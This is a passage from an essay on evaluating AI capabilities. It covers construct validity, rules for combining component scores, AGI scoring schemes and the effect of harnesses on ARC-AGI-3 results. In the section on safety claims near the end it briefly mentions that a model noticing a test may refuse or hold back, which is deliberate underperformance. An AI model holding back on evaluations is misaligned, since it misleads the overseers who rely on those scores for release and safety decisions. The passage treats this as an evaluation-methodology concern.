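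Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of ability. They argue that task demands and limits on computation can also cause failures. In one example, an experimental model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who wanted to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few internal processing steps but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more steps. A model's score when it has too little computation is therefore weak evidence of what it could do with more.

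They also describe *mechanistic chauvinism*, the mistake of assuming that a model's success doesn't reflect a genuine ability if the model works differently from humans. Suppose a network learns a general method of addition that no person uses. It can add because its method works for new numbers, unlike a network that has only memorised a long list of sums. On their view, whether a system has an ability depends on how general and flexible its method is, not on how closely it resembles a human's.

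Millière and Rathkopf would still let evaluators start from human categories. They treat these as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", categories that guide where researchers look first without setting conditions a system must meet. For example, researchers would begin with human planning, study how models solve planning problems, and revise the category based on what they find. After several rounds, they might arrive at categories specific to language models.

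This is a good reply to the claim that human categories are useless for AI, but it creates a risk. If every failure could be due to an auxiliary factor and every unusual success counts, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf propose a test: a failure is auxiliary if it is caused by parts of the system that don't contribute when the model succeeds. This is the right test, but applying it requires knowing how the model succeeds, and researchers often don't know that. Until they do, it seems fair to expect anyone who blames an auxiliary factor to remove it and show that the score rises.

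### Why scores rise together

Even if several planning tests correlate in language models, the correlation has at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications for whether "planning" names a capacity.

One possible explanation for agreement between test scores is that the construct causes them. Planning ability might make test scores agree in the same way that air temperature makes thermometers in neighbouring gardens agree. Factor analysis usually assumes this structure, with the construct as a factor.

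A construct can also be a mere summary of the scores. A cost-of-living index combines the prices of many goods, and it rises when bread gets dearer, but a rise in the index doesn't make bread dearer. A summary construct *I* has the formula

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each *x* is a test score and the weights, *w*, are someone's choice. The parts of an index don't have to correlate, but leaving one out changes what the index means. Tests of a causal construct should correlate, and the evaluator can replace one with another as long as both measure the construct well.

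Scores can also correlate because the abilities reinforce one another. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed this explanation, which they call *mutualism*, in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006). People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often attribute this to a single general factor. The paper shows that the same pattern can arise without a general factor if different mental processes benefit each other during development. For example, a larger vocabulary might help a child learn to reason, and better reasoning might help the child work out what new words mean.

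A much simplified version shows how this could work in language models. Suppose drafting and revising plans would reach the levels K₁ and K₂ by themselves, but each also benefits from the other during training:

x₁ = K₁ + mx₂

x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

Suppose drafting and revising are separate abilities that improve each other. Drafting would reach level K₁ alone and revising K₂, but each also gains *m* times the other's final level. If K₁ is 10, K₂ is 20 and *m* is 0.3, drafting ends up at 17.6 and revising at 25.3. If K₁ and K₂ vary equally between models and are uncorrelated, the final levels still correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), which is .55 when *m* is 0.3. With more abilities that all raised one another equally, every pair would have the same correlation, and a single factor would fit the correlations perfectly. We therefore can't conclude from a good fit that one ability causes the scores.

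On the mutualist view, a total intelligence score is only a summary, though the correlations behind it are real. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that the general factor would then have no causal role, and that looking for its basis in genes or the brain would be pointless.

The evidence for mutualism in humans is disputed. If abilities reinforce one another as children grow, we might expect the general factor to strengthen with age. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The factor strengthened slightly up to about age ten, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests given at each age. The paper did not confirm mutualism, but it reports important limitations.

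Training copies of one language model differently can also help separate the three explanations. Suppose an evaluator trains one copy on drafting plans, immediately tests how well it revises them, and then gives this copy and an untouched one the same further general training. If the drafting practice raised an ability that causes both scores, revising should improve immediately. If drafting only helps the model learn to revise, the difference between the copies should appear during the further training. If "planning" is just a summary of unrelated abilities, the drafting practice should not improve revising at either stage.

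The evaluator needs to check that the first copy is still better at drafting after the general training, because if it has lost that advantage, it has nothing left to help with revising. Both tests need the usual controls for auxiliary demands. If revising never improves, the practice may have been too narrow to affect a shared ability, so an evaluator would want to see the same result with several kinds of practice before calling the construct a summary.

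### Keep, split, label or drop

An evaluator can use this evidence to choose between four ways of treating a construct.

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as one capacity | Tests in different formats agree; the score predicts new tasks better than general ability does; changing the capacity changes all its tests but not unrelated ones | One score, with its margin of error |
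| Split it | The parts have reliable scores; separate scores predict new test takers' results better than one score does; interventions change one part without the other, in both directions | A score for each part |
| Use it as a label | The parts are useful but only loosely related, or nobody has shown what connects them; people still need a name for the collection | The list of parts and their scores; any total only with its formula |
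| Drop it | Reliable tests of it don't agree; the score adds nothing to predictions from other measures; no intervention affects it separately | The results of the individual tasks, without the construct's name |

The table distinguishes between lacking evidence that a construct names a real capacity and having evidence that it doesn't. Two tests may fail to agree because they are noisy, the sample contains too few models, or one test has a strict answer format. An evaluator should therefore show that the tests are reliable enough to have detected agreement before dropping the construct. While the evidence is missing, the safest choice is to use the construct as a label, since a label doesn't imply that one capacity lies behind the scores.

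The right decision can also differ between populations and change over time. Updating, for example, might be a separate ability in people but not in language models. Self-regulation is at best a label, but the evidence on executive functions in people supports splitting them, provided that the report also covers what they have in common. If the later analysis is right, inhibition should no longer be scored separately.

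Symbolic planning may need to be split into two abilities, but the evidence that they are separate is still too weak to be sure. Situational awareness should remain a label for now, because its definitions have so little in common that a total score would mean something different under each. Self-modelling is also a label, although some of its parts, such as predicting one's own behaviour, already have their own tests. Restructuring, a part of insight, should be properly tested as a separate capacity. The "aha" experience should be left out of test batteries for language models until someone finds a way to measure it.

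## Combining component scores into a claim

Suppose a planning battery gives a model 0.9 for drafting plans, 0.9 for noticing when a plan has gone wrong, and 0.2 for revising it. An evaluator who wants one number for planning could use any of these rules:

| Rule | Result | If revising rises to 0.4 | If drafting rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
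| Product | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Each rule assumes a different view of planning. The mean lets good drafting make up for poor revising, and its value of 0.67 is the model's chance of success on an item drawn at random from the three tests. The minimum assumes that the weakest component limits planning, so a model that scored 0.2 on all three tests would get the same result. The product assumes that planning is a series of steps that must all succeed and that fail independently, which makes 0.16 the chance of finishing a job that needs all three. If the failures tend to occur together, that chance can rise to at most 0.2. Products also shrink as components are added (ten scores of 0.9 give 0.35), so they can't be compared between batteries with different numbers of components.

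*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates three questions about any combined score: whether the components share a scale, whether the trade-offs between them are acceptable, and whether the result supports the intended claim. Putting two tests on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 worth the same on both. Weighting them equally doesn't give them equal influence either. If models range from 0.1 to 0.9 on a revising test but from 0.85 to 0.90 on a drafting test, their ranking will depend almost entirely on revising. AwarenessBench averages four dimensions, which doesn't by itself answer any of the three questions.

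### Ten components at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide it into ten components based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, give each a maximum of 10%, and add them up. A total of 100% means AGI. These were their scores in October 2025:

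| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the systems by hand, so another grader could reach a different total. The parts within each component are also weighted. Planning, for example, is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning and contributes at most 1% to the total.

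Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which a system with no memory storage loses exactly as much as one with no speed. Reynolds thinks that a system unable to retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence. The choice of weights noticeably changes GPT-5's total, which would fall to 51% if memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, and rise to 63% if memory storage didn't count at all.

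Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They call their weights one of many possible choices, warn that a system could score 90% with no memory storage, and recommend reporting the profile of component scores as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits taking the lowest component score better than adding the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a century of test construction supports the theory behind the ten components, but not the weights or the rule for adding the scores.

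Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single rule by using a whole family of them:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The *s* are the component scores, *n* is their number, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary mean when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and the minimum as *p* approaches −∞. For the three planning scores, these four values are 0.67, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.20. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

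This method gives uneven profiles lower scores, but it involves arbitrary choices. A system with perfect scores on nine components and zero on the tenth would get about 38%, mainly because of the range Fourati chose for *p*. A zero also makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would raise this to about 39%. Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark (10% to 18%, depending on the version), but this is weak support for the formula because the percentages measure different things.

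### Placing a system among adults

Burnell and colleagues propose a profile without a total. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The evaluator tests the system on tasks for each of their ten faculties. The tasks should be unpublished, vary in format and difficulty, and go through an independent check.
2. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
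3. For each faculty, the evaluator calculates the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms.

A system might be at the 85th percentile of adults for memory and the 30th for attention. Percentiles put all the faculties on one scale, but they show only rank. Suppose adults average 92% on an attention test with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 60% on a reasoning test with a standard deviation of 20. A system that scores 88% on attention and 40% on reasoning is at about the 2nd percentile for attention and the 16th for reasoning. Its attention score is only 4 points below the average, which may not matter in practice.

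One of their example profiles is a system above the human median on all ten faculties, which is a much higher standard than matching an average adult. If the faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would meet it. Even if every pair correlated at .50, only about one in eleven would. Falling below the median on one faculty shows a relative weakness, but most adults also fall below it on at least one.

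Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be badly worded or too similar, they may not isolate the intended faculty, and the system may answer differently each time. Repeating the test helps only with the last. The human sample adds a fourth source. With 200 adults, a percentile rank near the median has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the 99th percentile depends on the top two scorers.

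The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### From good components to a good whole

A system can have every component and still fail at the overall task, because it also has to use each one at the right time and pass the results to the others. A model might notice a broken constraint whenever an evaluator asks about it, but never check for one unprompted. This is partly why Burnell and colleagues include two combined faculties, problem solving and social cognition.

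An integrated task can reveal failures that component scores miss. Suppose a model scores 0.9 each on drafting a plan, noticing problems and revising the plan. The product rule predicts that it will finish 73% of projects that require all three, but it finishes 45%. The evaluator first tests the model on equally long projects in which nothing goes wrong, to check whether length explains the shortfall. If the model does well on those, the evaluator repeats the original projects with a reminder to check the plan after each step. A rise to 70% would suggest that the model had the components but didn't use them without prompting. If the model had instead finished 85% of the original projects without the reminder, some component would be less necessary than the evaluator thought, or another could compensate for it.

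An integrated task is still a test, so the evaluator also needs to check the results against real work. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of cognitive faculties can't replace trials of a system in the workflow where people will use it, and that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to practical performance. ADeLe's ratings predict success on new benchmarks fairly well, but that isn't evidence of how a system will perform in a workplace. The insurance company that wants to send out confident answers could run the whole arrangement, including the staff checks, on last month's questions and count the errors that would have reached customers.

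The trial has to cover every use the company intends to approve. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives the example of a firm that wants to use a system for legal research on both termination clauses and reasonable notice. Success with routine questions about termination clauses doesn't make up for failure on questions about reasonable notice.

### Whether the score belongs to the model or the system

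Evaluators usually run a model inside a *harness*, the software that passes it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two harnesses. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

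| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several. The difference between the harnesses is far too large and consistent to dismiss as variation between runs. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

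The percentages depend on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but a typical person doesn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are harder than the ones in the table.

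Which result is more informative depends on the construct. If the construct is the ability to work out an unfamiliar game, keeping good notes is an auxiliary demand, and the Standard harness score understates that ability. If the construct includes deciding what to remember, the Provider Adapter does part of the task for the model. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies.

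OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible because the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move.

A harness can also contain its builder's knowledge of the task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its features are not specific to these games.

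Comparisons between models should still use the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Researchers also disagree about whether to test an AI system as a whole. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and its parts may be impossible to separate. They acknowledge that a system with internet access could pass a history test by searching rather than remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a weak memory. The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* objects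 to disabling any part of an AI system, and asks how anyone would decide which parts are workarounds.

The purpose of the evaluation can often determine which configuration to test. A company choosing a product should test the exact configuration it will use, while a researcher comparing models needs to run them all in the same harness. In either case, the report should name the model version, harness, tools, reasoning setting and number of runs.

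### What an evaluator may claim

The following claims about Astra go from the most modest to the most ambitious, and each needs different evidence:

1. *Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness.* This needs only an accurate record of the test, its scoring rule and the configuration.
2. *Astra would score about the same on other games of this kind.* The evaluator needs new games, several runs and a margin of error.
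3. *Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.* This needs controls for auxiliary demands and shortcuts, and similar results in other formats.
4. *Astra does this better than most adults.* This needs results from people tested under the same conditions, and evidence of measurement invariance.
5. *Astra will learn to use unfamiliar software at work.* This needs an integrated task and a trial with real software and real work.
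6. *Astra has a general capacity to learn new skills.* This needs the evidence that justifies keeping a construct as one capacity, from agreement between tests, predictions and interventions.

ARC Prize's results fully support the first claim. They give some support to the second because the games were not public, but each setting was run only once. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

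The claims in the list do not always build on one another. A workplace trial could justify the fifth claim even if nobody knew which components were responsible. No score justifies the sixth claim for a construct that is only a label, such as situational awareness.

Low scores need separate treatment, especially when a safety decision depends on a model being *unable* to do something. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model that scored 0.2 on revising plans. It argues that a long cyberattack requires revising plans, so the model can't carry one out. This argument depends on three assumptions:

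- *The score reflects the best the model can do.* A poor harness can hide an ability, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that notices a test may refuse or hold back.
- *The attack requires this component.* The forum post *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* proposes watching for dangerous combinations of components as an early warning, but concedes that it is hard to know which ones a dangerous task strictly needs.
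- *Nothing else can supply it.* A long input can partly replace long-term memory, and a person or another program could revise the plan.

Complete failure on the dangerous task itself is better evidence, but it has limits too. If a model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. Even at 1%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The laboratory can claim that its testers failed to get the model to carry out the attack in 50 attempts with certain tools and prompts. To argue that the model cannot do it, the laboratory would need many more attempts, further training aimed at the task, the best available harness, and independent testers who also fail. It would have to repeat the work when better tools appeared.

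The higher of two scores is therefore usually the safer guide to what a model might do. For Astra, that is the 99.9% scored with the Provider Adapter, which uses documented features that any developer can switch on.
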